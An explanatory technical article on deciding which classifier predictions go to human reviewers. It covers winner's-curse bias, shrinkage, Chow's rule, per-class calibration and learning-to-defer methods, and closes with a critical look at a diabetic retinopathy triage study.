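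An organisation can list the right classes even if its forecast for them is wrong. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two errors in experiments that pick the best of several treatments. The first is the gap between the chosen treatment's estimated and true values. The second is regret, the benefit lost by not choosing the truly best treatment. In the example with 100 equal classes, the forecast is 17 points too low for the listed classes, but regret is zero because every list is equally good. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected averages were the best guide for choosing, even where they gave badly biased forecasts. An organisation should therefore use all its labels to choose the list and correct the forecast afterwards.

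### Correcting the forecast

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a common value:

corrected accuracy = w × observed accuracy + (1 − w) × common value, with w = A / (A + σ_k²).

Here A is the true variance between classes and σ_k² is the sampling variance for class k. A is estimated by subtraction as above and set to zero if the result is negative. In the example with equal classes, the estimate of A should be near zero, so the corrected estimates are all close to 75% and most of the false gain disappears. If the observed standard deviation is 13 points instead, w is about 0.44, and a class with an observed accuracy of 50% gets a corrected estimate of 64%.

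This adjustment can change the order of the classes when they have different numbers of labels, but barely affects it when the numbers are equal. With the same A, a class with 2 right out of 4 moves from 50% to about 72%, while a class with 22 right out of 40 moves only from 55% to about 63%. The second class now ranks as worse, which makes sense because the evidence that it is inaccurate is much stronger.

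Ji and colleagues' prior also shrinks the estimates, but it has the weight of only two labels. Centred on 75%, it would raise the average for the ten lowest classes in the example from 58% to just under 60%. A prior that fits the data has the weight of about 24 labels when the true standard deviation is 8.7 points.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested shrinkage on language models' accuracy by topic. The method pulls each topic's raw average toward a prediction for that topic, based on information such as the model's confidence scores, rather than toward one common value. On multiple-choice questions, the resulting estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower on average than the raw averages.

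The other remedy is to collect fresh labels after choosing the ten classes. The organisation labels 20 new predictions from each class and uses only these 200 labels to forecast the gain. Because the new labels had no influence on the choice, they are as likely to overstate the classes' accuracy as to understate it. The forecast requires only the average accuracy across the ten classes, which 200 labels give to within about six percentage points. Since these classes cover a tenth of the cases, the forecast gain is accurate to within about 0.6 points, if people's accuracy is known.

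The fresh evidence has to be actual counts of right and wrong predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method still produced estimated gains of about 60%, because it used a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to predict their results. Training separate models on separate halves of the data doesn't reliably solve this, because the second model can also be biased. Likewise, a classifier's scores on new cases can't confirm that its worst classes are as bad as they look.

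If no more labels are available, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method for calculating valid confidence intervals from the same data that produced the ranking. The method works for the top k options as well as the single winner, so it could be used for a list of ten classes.

Once the system is running, reviewers' decisions soon reveal the true accuracy of a class that was listed through bad luck, but a class left off through good luck can stay off indefinitely because nobody checks it. Saketos and colleagues found the same problem in their setting, where only reviewed cases get a label. Their algorithm avoids it by replacing each estimated accuracy with a cautious lower bound. Over 10,000 rounds, a group with 15 right out of 20 counts as only 24% accurate, and one with 150 right out of 200 counts as 59%. Groups with few labels therefore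 go to people first, and the model takes them over only when there is enough evidence that it can handle them.

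## Is the predicted class the right basis for routing, or should each case be judged on its own?

Judging each case on its own is better in principle, because some of a model's "lizard" predictions are much more likely to be right than others. In practice, the benefit depends on how well the organisation can identify the predictions likely to be wrong. A router can use the predicted class, the model's score, both together, or a learned rule that also predicts whether the reviewer would get the case right.

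### Chow's rule

Let θ(x) be the probability that the model's prediction for case x is right. The accuracy of a predicted class, θ_k, is the average of θ(x) over the cases where the model predicts k. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, the rule that Chow published in 1970 sends case x to a person when

θ(x) ≤ 1 − c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of classes, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) notes that the proof is almost immediate. The total expected loss has one term per case, which is 1 − θ(x) if the prediction stands and c if a person takes over. The choice for one case doesn't affect any other term, so choosing the smaller term for each case minimizes the total.

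With a fixed review budget, the organisation sets the threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the budget. If reviewers are equally accurate on every case, reviewing those cases improves accuracy at least as much as reviewing any other set of the same size, including one chosen by predicted class.

Suppose a model predicts class A for 100 cases and class B for another 100. Its A predictions are right 60% of the time, but half of them have a 95% chance of being right and the other half only 25%. Its B predictions all have a 75% chance. Reviewers who make no mistakes have time for 100 cases. If cases are routed by predicted class, they review all of A and correct 40 errors on average. If cases are routed by their individual chance of being wrong, they review the less reliable half of A and 50 cases of B, and correct 37.5 + 12.5 = 50. The difference is larger if they only have time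 for 50 cases, because a random half of A contains 20 errors and the less reliable half contains 37.5.

Chow's rule depends only on whether θ(x) is above a threshold. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether θ(x) is 0.88 or 0.96. With a fixed budget, the order of the cases is enough, so scores that are too high everywhere do no harm if a higher score always means a higher chance of being right.

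But the guarantee depends on the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. A router has to use the model's scores, which can rank the cases in the wrong order.

### Scores that mislead by class

Suppose the model in the example gives scores of 0.97 to the strong half of A, 0.60 to the weak half, and 0.55 to every B prediction. The 100 lowest scores then all belong to B, and reviewers who take those cases correct only 25 errors, compared with 40 from the class list and 32.5 from choosing 100 cases at random. Comparing the average score with overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the two are almost the same, at about 67% and 67.5%.

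Routing by score can catch fewer errors than routing by predicted class, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) imagine a model that diagnoses half its patients with one disease and half with another, always with a score of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right, so 60% of all diagnoses are right, as the score implies. Suppose there are 100 patients and perfect reviewers can see 50. Because every patient has the same score, routing by score amounts to choosing patients at random, which corrects 20 of the 40 errors on average. Routing by class would send reviewers the 50 patients with the first diagnosis and correct all 40 errors.

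Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this in ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection like CIFAR-100 but with ten classes. Among predictions with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the average score almost equalled the accuracy, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another. Those two figures probably exaggerate the spread, because about 92% of all scores were above 0.9, leaving few photographs in the lower bands. In the band above 0.9, scores were off by about one percentage point overall and about five percentage points for one class.

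To measure this for each class, Ji and colleagues calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for the predictions of class k:

ECE_k = Σ_b p_bk × |θ_bk − s_bk|.

Here p_bk is the share of the class's predictions in score band b, θ_bk is the accuracy of those predictions, and s_bk is their average score. For example, suppose 60 of 100 "lizard" predictions have an average score of 0.60 and are right 35% of the time, and the other 40 have an average score of 0.90 and are right 55% of the time. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.29.

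Low-accuracy classes tended to be less well calibrated on all five of Ji and colleagues' datasets. Chance accounts for some of this on CIFAR-100. With ten labels in a band, a perfectly calibrated class would show an average calibration error of about 12 points if its accuracy were 60%, but only about 6 points if it were 95%. Chance can't explain the same pattern on SVHN and DBpedia, which have thousands of labels per class. The models were mostly overconfident, so their scores tend to be too high in the classes with the most errors, and a single score threshold for all classes sends too few of those cases to reviewers.

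Measured calibration error can also be too low. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that sorting scores into bands never increases the measured error and often reduces it, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low in the same band. With the usual 15 bands, a recalibrated ImageNet model appeared to have an error of about 0.02. Finer bands showed that the error was at least twice that.

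### Correcting the score within each class

Gupta and Ramdas call a model top-label calibrated if its scores are right within each predicted class:

P(y = ŷ | score = s, ŷ = k) = s, for every class k and score s.

A doctor who receives a diagnosis with a score of 0.6 could then conclude that 60% of patients with the same diagnosis and the same score have that disease. Sorting predictions by such a score gives the best order for routing that is possible using only the predicted class and the original score.

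Their method corrects the scores one class at a time:

1. Take the labelled cases for which the model predicts class k, and mark each prediction right or wrong.
2. Sort these cases by score and divide them into bands of at least L cases each, with L between 50 and 150.
3. Calculate the share of right predictions in each band.
4. When the model predicts k for a new case, replace its score with the share for the band it falls in.

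In the example with classes A and B, this would turn the misleading scores into roughly 0.95, 0.25 and 0.75. Reviewers would get the weak half of A and 50 cases of B, and would again correct 50 errors. The predicted classes don't change, so the model's own accuracy stays the same. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the average error of the new scores is at most about √(1/(2L)), where L is the number of labels per band. That is 10 points with 50 labels per band and 7 points with 100. The bound holds for any model, but it requires at least L randomly drawn labels for every class.

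A class with fewer than 2L labels gets only one band, so every prediction of that class gets the same score, the class's observed accuracy. In the test on forest types, this happened to one class, which had 183 labels when L was 100. If it happens to every class, the method only ranks classes by accuracy.

The experiments show that the correction can easily have too few labels to work. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error within classes for all four networks tested, for example from 2.9 to 2.1 points for ResNet-110. The error in that network's worst band fell from 27.5 to 7.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the correction made all four networks worse, and the error for ResNet-110 rose from 12.7 to 14.5 points.

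Gupta and Ramdas blame splitting the labels by predicted class, since the model predicts some classes very rarely. They used 5,000 labels and 15 bands for each of 100 classes, or about three labels per band. If they had followed their own advice to have at least 50 labels per band, most classes would have had a single band. The most accurate method on CIFAR-100 corrected the model's output for each class using all 5,000 labels, rather than only those for predictions of that class. It reduced the error for ResNet-110 to 9.3 points.

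Sharing labels between classes saves so many because a smooth curve has only a few numbers to estimate. Kumar and colleagues show that correcting B separate bands to within an error of ε takes on the order of B/ε² labels. Fitting a curve first and then averaging it within bands takes about 1/ε² + B. For 100 classes with three bands each and an error of five points, that is 120,000 labels versus 700, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their own bands cover all classes together, so an organisation would have to add the class to the curve, for instance as

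log-odds(corrected score) = a + b × log-odds(score) + u_k,

where the log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)). All the labels help to fit a and b. Each class has its own offset, u_k, which shrinks towards zero when the class has few labels. If a is 0, b is 1 and the offset for "lizard" is −1, a "lizard" prediction with a score of 0.75 gets a corrected score of 0.52.

Giving each class its own score threshold has the same effect on routing. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits this idea to Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones.

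### Learning to defer

Even perfect scores measure only the model's reliability, not the reviewers'. Suppose the reviewers in the example are right just 30% of the time on the weak half of A, perhaps because those photographs are blurred, and always right on everything else. Sending them the weak half of A and 50 cases of B now adds 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 correct answers, while sending them all of B adds 25. Ranking the classes by how much more accurate the reviewers are than the model puts B first, since the difference is 25 percentage points for B and only 5 for A. In this example, measuring the reviewers' accuracy helps more than judging each case separately.

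Let h(x) be the probability that a reviewer gets case x right. By Okati and colleagues' result, the best router sends the cases with the largest h(x) − θ(x), as long as it is positive. Researchers call it *learning to defer* when a program learns such a rule from examples, often while training the classifier as well. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, write the joint problem as

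minimise P(final answer ≠ y), subject to P(r(x) = 1) ≤ b,

where b is the review budget and r(x) is the router's choice. The final answer is the reviewer's if r(x) is 1 and the classifier's if r(x) is 0. The program chooses the classifier and the router together, so the classifier can neglect cases that reviewers handle well and become more accurate on the rest. It needs training cases with both a true label and a reviewer's answer. In a chest X-ray project, the label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists and the answer that of another radiologist working alone.

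This joint problem is hard even in a simple setting. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier and the router each divide the cases with a straight line (or, with many features, a flat surface). Suppose also that some pair of lines produces no errors. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe.

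The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding two lines such that a case is positive only if it lies on the correct side of both. If the reviewer always answers "negative", the final answer is positive only when the router leaves the case to the classifier and the classifier answers "positive". An efficient way to find a good classifier and router would therefore also solve the known hard problem.

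This result concerns the worst case when both the classifier and the router are trained. Someone using a black-box classifier has to train only the router. If a straight line separates the cases that only the model gets right from those that only the reviewer gets right, linear programming finds that line quickly.

For larger problems, Mozannar and colleagues train a network with one output for each class and one for "defer", scaled to add up to 1. The loss for each training case is

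−2 × log(output for the true class + output for "defer" if the reviewer was right).

If the network outputs 0.2 for the true class and 0.7 for "defer", the loss is 0.21 when the reviewer is right and 3.22 when the reviewer is wrong. The network can therefore achieve a low loss on cases the reviewer gets right without learning to classify them. If some setting of the network makes no errors, any setting that minimizes the loss also makes none. Training may not reach that minimum, although it did in the paper's simple linear tests.

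The table compares the accuracy of this method's final answers with that of two simpler methods. "Score threshold" sends cases with low scores to human reviewers. "Compare confidence" trains a separate model to predict the reviewer's errors and sends a case to the reviewer if the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the reviewer. Raghu and colleagues used that approach for photographs of patients' eyes.

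| Task | Joint training | Score threshold | Compare confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5% | 74.7% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, real people | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| Photographs in 16 classes, heavy noise | 75.5% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 89.9% | 90.5% |

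The simulated expert is perfect on five of the ten classes and guesses on the others, so a router gains a lot by learning which classes the expert is good at. Real people's accuracy varies less from class to class. The plain score threshold was more accurate than joint training on five of the nine tasks with real human answers, and the largest difference in either direction was 1.4 points.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying "compare confidence" first and write that it outperforms the score threshold, but in their results it did so on only three of the nine tasks. They did not test routing by a list of classes, which might do well with the simulated expert, whose skill depends entirely on the class.

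### Several experts, and what to show them

Newer methods can choose among several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that many earlier training losses divide one total among the classes and the experts. Suppose the likeliest class has a probability of 0.8 and a single expert is right 90% of the time on such cases. One common loss trains the model toward outputs of 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 for the class and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for the expert. Adding an identical second expert lowers these targets to 0.29 for the class and 0.32 for each expert. Deferring to an expert is still the best choice, but by a smaller margin, and cases that several experts get right have more weight in training. One proposed remedy credits only one correct expert per case, but training then lowers the outputs of the other correct experts,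 which can keep a rarely needed specialist from being chosen.

In their alternative, one part of the network estimates the class probabilities and a separate part estimates each expert's chance of being right. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, it did better than the common loss in all 36 matched comparisons. The two parts can also be separate networks trained one after the other, so a user who can't retrain the classifier could train only the part for the experts and compare its estimates with the classifier's corrected scores.

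Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also let the router choose what extra information to get for the expert, such as a search result. The router minimises the expected error plus the fees for the expert and the information. They show that an obvious training loss, which multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the information, can lead the router to the wrong expert. Suppose this total of error and fees is 0.10 for one expert without extra information and 0.90 with it, and 0.20 for another expert either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information, but a router trained with this loss can pick the second, because the 0.90 counts against the first expert even though that option would never be used.

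All these methods need reviewers' answers as well as true labels. The training procedure from DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, described earlier, reduces the number of answers needed, but a learned router still needs retraining when the reviewers change.

### Groups other than predicted classes

An organisation can also route by groups that are not defined by the predicted class, such as customers of a certain age who live alone. But there may be far too many groups to measure. Five age bands, five ethnic groups, two genders and six kinds of household make 300 combinations, and 20 labels for each would total 6,000.

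Ha (2022), in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, searches for the worst combination with Bayesian optimisation. The target is

x* = argmin_x M_x,

where M_x is the model's performance on subgroup x. Ha measures a few subgroups, then fits a statistical model that predicts the performance of the others and how uncertain each prediction is. The next subgroup to measure is the one with the largest expected improvement on the worst result so far. Similar subgroups share information in this model, so a bad result for one makes its neighbours look suspicious too. Ji and colleagues' search treats every class separately.

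On census data, where the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, Ha found the worst subgroup after measuring about 100 subgroups. On bicycle rental data, it took 50 to 70. Random and exhaustive search took many more. At 20 labels per subgroup, the census search would use about 2,000 labels. As with a list of classes, the worst subgroup needs fresh labels before anyone relies on its estimated accuracy.

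Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups where people know something that the models don't. They start with a set of models and find a group of cases, S, that none of them can tell apart. Formally,

|Cov(f(x), y | x in S)| ≤ α

for every model f in the set, where Cov is the covariance and α is a small number. If a reviewer's answers still go up and down with the truth inside S, the reviewer must be using information that the models miss.

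One study compared eight leading models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. Overall, the three radiologists were no better than the models at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight models predicted atelectasis, the radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients who didn't have it. All three also scored higher than every model on a measure of correlation with the truth for this group. The group is close to a predicted class because it depends only on what the models predict.

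Sending these patients to a radiologist would achieve little, however. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had atelectasis, so the models were right 72% of the time. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 real cases. The second correctly cleared 20 and missed 29, and the third correctly cleared 8 and missed 7. The first and third would therefore each add one correct answer, and the second would lose nine. If a missed case does even 15% more harm than a false alarm, all three would make the results worse.

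The radiologists' answers are still useful when combined with the models' predictions. When the first radiologist agreed with the models, 79% of the patients had atelectasis, compared with 49% when the radiologist disagreed. A hospital could order another test for the 35 patients on whom the radiologist and the models disagreed. Alur and colleagues' general method uses answers in this way by fitting a formula within each group that predicts the truth from the reviewer's answer. It ignores the answer where doing so doesn't worsen the prediction.

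### When a list of classes is still reasonable

Some suppliers return only a class, without a score. The user can still try to predict the model's errors from the inputs, but training a program to do that for photographs or text usually takes many more labels than ranking the classes by error rate does.

Having few labels is a weaker argument for a class list, since routing by raw score needs no labels. But it does rule out most methods that combine class and score. With 100 classes, even two score bands per class with 50 labels in each would take 10,000 labels, whereas 1,000 are enough for a rough class list. If scores are available, the same 1,000 labels could instead be used to fit one shared curve with a small offset for each class.

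An organisation that has scores can test both rules on the cases where they disagree. Suppose each rule sends 10% of all cases to people, including 4% that both rules send. Each rule then sends 6% that the other does not. An expert labels 100 random cases from each of these two sets. If the model is wrong on 40% of the cases that only the class list sends and 55% of those that only the score threshold sends, and reviewers are equally accurate on both sets, the score threshold gives higher overall accuracy, by 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points.

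Some organisations will accept a slightly less accurate rule because a list of ten classes is easy to audit. A table of 100 thresholds is harder to check, and a learned router is harder still. A simple compromise is to review predictions of the listed classes only if their scores are below a single published cut-off. In the example with accurate scores, a cut-off of 0.9 would exempt the high-scoring half of class A predictions from review and free 50 reviews for class B.

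## What did the diabetic retinopathy study find?

Raghu and colleagues compared an algorithm with doctors on photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. The doctors made the wrong decision on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Ji cites the study as evidence that finer estimates of performance improve the division of work between people and a model, but those estimates explain only part of the gain.

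### The disease and the grades

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that high blood sugar can cause. It is treatable if doctors catch it early, but it remains a leading cause of blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade each one from 1 to 5: 1 for no disease, 2 for mild, 3 for moderate, 4 for severe and 5 for proliferative, the most advanced stage. Patients with grade 3 or above are "referable", meaning they need to see a specialist promptly. The study groups the images into two classes, referable and not referable.

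A diabetic retinopathy grade can depend on a single red dot. If the dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel) and nothing else is wrong, the disease is mild, but if it is a small bleed, the disease is moderate and the patient needs a referral. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) lists this distinction among the common causes of disagreement, along with dust on the lens that looks like disease. Most of the images used to train the algorithm have only one to three grades. Doctors disagreed about referral on more than 20% of images in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same kind of data.

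To test the algorithm, Raghu and colleagues needed a more reliable grade for each image, so they used a smaller set of photographs from Krause and colleagues. Three retina specialists had graded each of these images separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Raghu and colleagues treat this "adjudicated" grade as the truth. Each image also has grades from individual doctors, typically more than ten, which lets the researchers measure the human error rate for each image. If 3 of 12 doctors disagree with the adjudicated decision, the human error on that image is 25%.

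The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. Krause and colleagues compared three ophthalmologists with the specialists' consensus. Each ophthalmologist caught only about 75% of the referable cases but correctly cleared about 98% of the other images.

### Dividing the images

Let g(x) be the algorithm's error on image x, and let f(x, k) be the human error after k units of effort. A unit could be a few minutes of one doctor's time, but in this study it is one doctor's grade. Raghu and colleagues divide the images into a set S for the algorithm and a set T for the doctors, and choose how many grades, k_x, to buy for each image in T:

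minimise Σ_{x in S} g(x) + Σ_{x in T} f(x, k_x), subject to Σ_{x in T} k_x ≤ B.

B is the total number of grades available. Unlike the earlier formula for classes, this one has a separate error for every image and lets several people review the same case.

To simplify the problem, they give every image in T the same number of grades, as nearly as possible. If the budget is c grades per image and the algorithm takes a share α of the images, each remaining image gets c/(1 − α) grades. Now start with the algorithm deciding everything. Handing image x to the doctors changes the total error by

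τ(x) = f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x),

which the authors call the triage score. Doctors should get the images with the lowest scores, and the algorithm should keep the rest.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images and can pay for 1,000 grades. If the algorithm decides 600 images, the other 400 can have 2.5 grades each on average. All 400 get two grades, the 200 that the triage score ranks hardest get a third, and the majority then decides.

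A tie counts as "not referable", so an image with two grades is referred only if both doctors grade it as referable. Two doctors who each catch 75% of referable cases would catch 56% this way if their mistakes were independent. The second grade therefore reduces false alarms but adds missed cases, and a real majority vote requires at least three grades. The appendix repeats the analysis with lower thresholds, under which a tie leads to a referral, and the conclusions are the same.

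### Predicting who will be wrong

Nobody knows f and g for a new image, so Raghu and colleagues trained programs to predict them. Their main algorithm is a neural network that outputs a probability for each of the five grades. Adding the probabilities of grades 3, 4 and 5 gives m(x), the predicted probability that the patient is referable. The algorithm refers the patients with the highest m(x), up to the number that the doctors' majority votes referred.

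Two small networks then predict errors from the main network's internal representation of the image, taken from the layer just before its final output. One learns to predict whether the main network's referral decision matches the doctors' grades. The other trains only on images with at least two grades. Each image's grades are split into two equal groups, and the network learns to predict whether both groups lead to the same referral decision. The triage score is the predicted human error minus the predicted algorithm error.

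The second network therefore predicts disagreement between doctors, which is not quite the same as error. If every doctor misses the same small bleed, they all agree and the image looks easy. Such shared mistakes are common enough to matter. In one of Krause and colleagues' sets, the majority of three ophthalmologists judged 34 of the 210 referable images to be non-referable.

A simpler method is to estimate disagreement from the main network's probabilities. Raghu and colleagues proved in a 2018 paper that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the network lacks, such as the patient's history. Suppose an image fits two kinds of patient equally well. Doctors refer every patient of the first kind and none of the second, so they never disagree. The network can't distinguish the two kinds and outputs a 50% probability of referral, which implies that two doctors would disagree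 half the time. A network trained directly on disagreements can learn that doctors don't disagree about such images.

In practice, the direct method did only slightly better than the simpler one. The 2018 paper measured how often each method gave a higher score to an image on which doctors disagreed than to one on which they agreed. The direct method did so 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the simpler method. On the adjudicated images, the direct method scored an image where the doctors' majority differed from the consensus above one where it matched 81.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the simpler method.

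Someone with a black-box classifier could not copy either error predictor exactly, because both need access to the inside of the main network. But the study also tested a triage score that uses only the output,

m(x) × (1 − m(x)),

which is highest when m(x) is 0.5 and close to zero when the network is almost certain. Doctors get the images with the highest values. This is essentially routing by score, and it also beat both the doctors and the algorithm working alone, though by less than the error predictors did.

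### Which result the 3.5% describes

Raghu and colleagues attribute the 3.5% to "optimal triage" but don't say which triage score or how many grades they used to get it. They tested limits of one, two and three grades per image. They tried ranking by predicted errors and, as an ideal, by the true error rates, which nobody would have in practice.

The figure most likely describes triage by the error predictors with a budget of one grade per image. Right after giving it, the authors write that better triage could probably achieve more, which they would have little reason to say if they had already used the true error rates. The 5.5% error for doctors also appears to be that of a single grade. With three grades per image, a majority vote would lower the doctors' own error, so comparing the figure with 5.5% would be unfair. The authors also use one grade per image when they directly compare the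 two practical scores. On this reading, "optimal" refers to the best value of α.

The ideal ranking did much better than the predicted one, and the authors conclude that improving triage may now be worth more than further improving diagnosis. That goes a little far, because the ideal ranking uses the answers. To calculate the algorithm's "true" error on an image, they drew one doctor's grade for every image and counted the referrals. They then had the algorithm refer the same number of patients and checked its decisions against the adjudicated grades. They repeated this 2,000 times and recorded how often the algorithm was wrong on each image. (The formula in the main text has referable and non-referable images the wrong way round, but the listing in the appendix is correct.)

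Only the number of referrals changes between repetitions, so the algorithm is either always right or always wrong about an image far from the cut-off. For such images, the ideal ranking is based on whether the algorithm actually made a mistake. No predictor given only the photograph could match that, since two very similar photographs can have different correct answers. The gap between the two rankings therefore doesn't show how much a better predictor could help.

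Even the ideal ranking is not the best possible, because it uses the error of a single doctor, whereas the formula uses the error after c/(1 − α) grades. Suppose single doctors are wrong 30% of the time on an image and the algorithm is wrong 25% of the time. The ranking favours the algorithm. But if the image would get five independent grades, the majority would be wrong only 16% of the time, so the doctors should grade it.

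### How much of the gain comes from extra doctors

The doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. If only one doctor could grade each image, the best division would send doctors only that 5%. Sending them a larger share can help only because automating the other images frees doctors, so that several can vote on each image they receive.

Pooling doctors' grades reduces errors even without an algorithm. Based on figures from Krause and colleagues for 1,813 images, single ophthalmologists made the wrong referral decision on 3.7% to 4.9% of images, while the majority vote of three was wrong on 3.6%. Raghu and colleagues didn't test giving each routed image only one grade, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 4% to 3.5% comes from choosing the right images and how much comes from the extra votes.

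The two effects also depend on each other. If each doctor is right 70% of the time on an image, a majority of three independent doctors is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Extra grades help most when the triage score picks images that are hard for the algorithm but not for doctors.

A manager who plans to send 10% of cases to one reviewer each would budget for 0.1 reviews per case. The smallest budget in this study is one review per case, which is as much human work as having a doctor read every image. The study shows how to get fewer errors from the same number of doctors, but it gives little evidence about how many errors remain when most of the doctors' time is unavailable.

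### How firm the half-point gain is

The fall from 4% to 3.5% comes from a small number of images. Krause and colleagues adjudicated two sets, with 3,547 and 1,813 images clear enough to grade, and Raghu and colleagues don't say which one they used. Half a percentage point is about 18 images in the larger set and 9 in the smaller. If the doctors corrected 20 of the algorithm's errors in the smaller set and added 11 of their own, the net gain of 9 would have a standard error of between 5 and 6, so chance could explain it.

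The researchers also seem to have chosen α on the same images they used to measure the error. They "search over possible values" of α and evaluate the performance at each, and they don't mention holding any images back. The best result is therefore biased upwards by the winner's curse, but probably only slightly, because neighbouring values of α send mostly the same images to the doctors and a whole range of values beat both the algorithm and the doctors. A hospital has to fix α before it sees the results, so it should expect a slightly smaller gain than the best one in the study.

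The whole analysis is retrospective. The doctors had graded the images before anyone divided them, and the study simulates each division by drawing from those grades. It therefore cannot show how doctors would perform if most of the easy images disappeared from their work, or how they would react to the algorithm's opinion. One version of the analysis counted the algorithm's decision along with the doctors' grades, and the conclusions were the same.

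### Images on which the algorithm made no errors

Some hospitals may consider an algorithm's mistake worse than a doctor's. The study allows for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a cost, λ:

λ × Σ_{x in S} g(x) + Σ_{x in T} f(x, k_x).

If the algorithm makes no errors on some group of images, doctors don't need to take over that group, however large λ is. To find such a group, Raghu and colleagues sorted the images from easiest to hardest and looked for the algorithm's first error. When they sorted by m(x) × (1 − m(x)), the algorithm made no errors on the easiest 35% of images. When they used the error predictors, it made none on the easiest 44%. Both results held in all three repetitions of the training.

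In the smaller adjudicated set, the group with no errors was 44% of the images, or about 800, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%. That limit is somewhat optimistic, because the authors drew the group's boundary just before the first error. If λ is 100, an error rate of 0.4% counts as much as a 40% error rate among doctors, so the argument for automating these images at any λ depends on the true rate being zero.

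The appendix gives an example of how this can go wrong. It repeats the analysis on a second set of images, which have many individual grades but no adjudicated grade. The majority vote among half of each image's grades serves as the "truth", and the other half of the grades represent the doctors.

| | Adjudicated images | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm error | about 4% | about 10% |
| Images on which doctors are less error-prone | about 5% | about 10% |
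| Easiest share with no errors, by the algorithm's uncertainty | 35% | 16% |
| Easiest share with no errors, by the error predictors | 44% | 10% |

On the second set, one of the three repetitions of the error predictors ranked two of the algorithm's mistakes among the easiest images, about 10% of the way through the ranking. Without those two, the error-free share would have been 24%. A hospital that had tested only one of the other repetitions might have automated 24% of its images, believing they were safe. The simpler score, which had looked worse on the adjudicated images, did better on this set.

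In the second test, dividing the work between the algorithm and the doctors again beat using either alone. This makes it less likely that the main result is a fluke of one small test set. But the second test is easier on doctors, because a mistake that most of them share counts as the correct answer. Choosing α on one set and measuring the error on the other would have removed the doubt about α, but the paper reports no such test.

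### Would a list of predicted grades have worked?

The study supports Ji's general claim that detailed estimates help to divide the work, but it doesn't test Ji's rule, because it ranks individual images and can send two images with the same predicted grade to different places. Krause and colleagues give enough detail about a related algorithm to show what selecting images by predicted grade might do. They compared the algorithm's grades with the adjudicated grades on 1,813 images, and the next table regroups their counts by predicted grade.

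| Predicted grade | Images | Grade correct | Wrong referral decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1,366 | 99% | 3 |
| Mild | 120 | 36% | 3 |
| Moderate | 218 | 45% | 118 |
| Severe | 88 | 53% | 1 |
| Proliferative | 21 | 57% | 4 |

Accuracy differs greatly between predicted grades, as it must for a class list to be useful. "Mild" predictions are the least accurate, but sending them to doctors would catch few wrong referral decisions, because most of those images show no disease and neither "no disease" nor "mild" leads to a referral. "Moderate" predictions make up 12% of the images and contain 118 of the 129 wrong referral decisions. A hospital should therefore measure how often each prediction leads to the wrong decision rather than how often the grade is exactly right.

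Krause and colleagues suggest that people could review every image the algorithm flags as positive. For referral, those are the images with a predicted grade of "moderate", "severe" or "proliferative". They make up 18% of the images and include 123 of the 129 errors.

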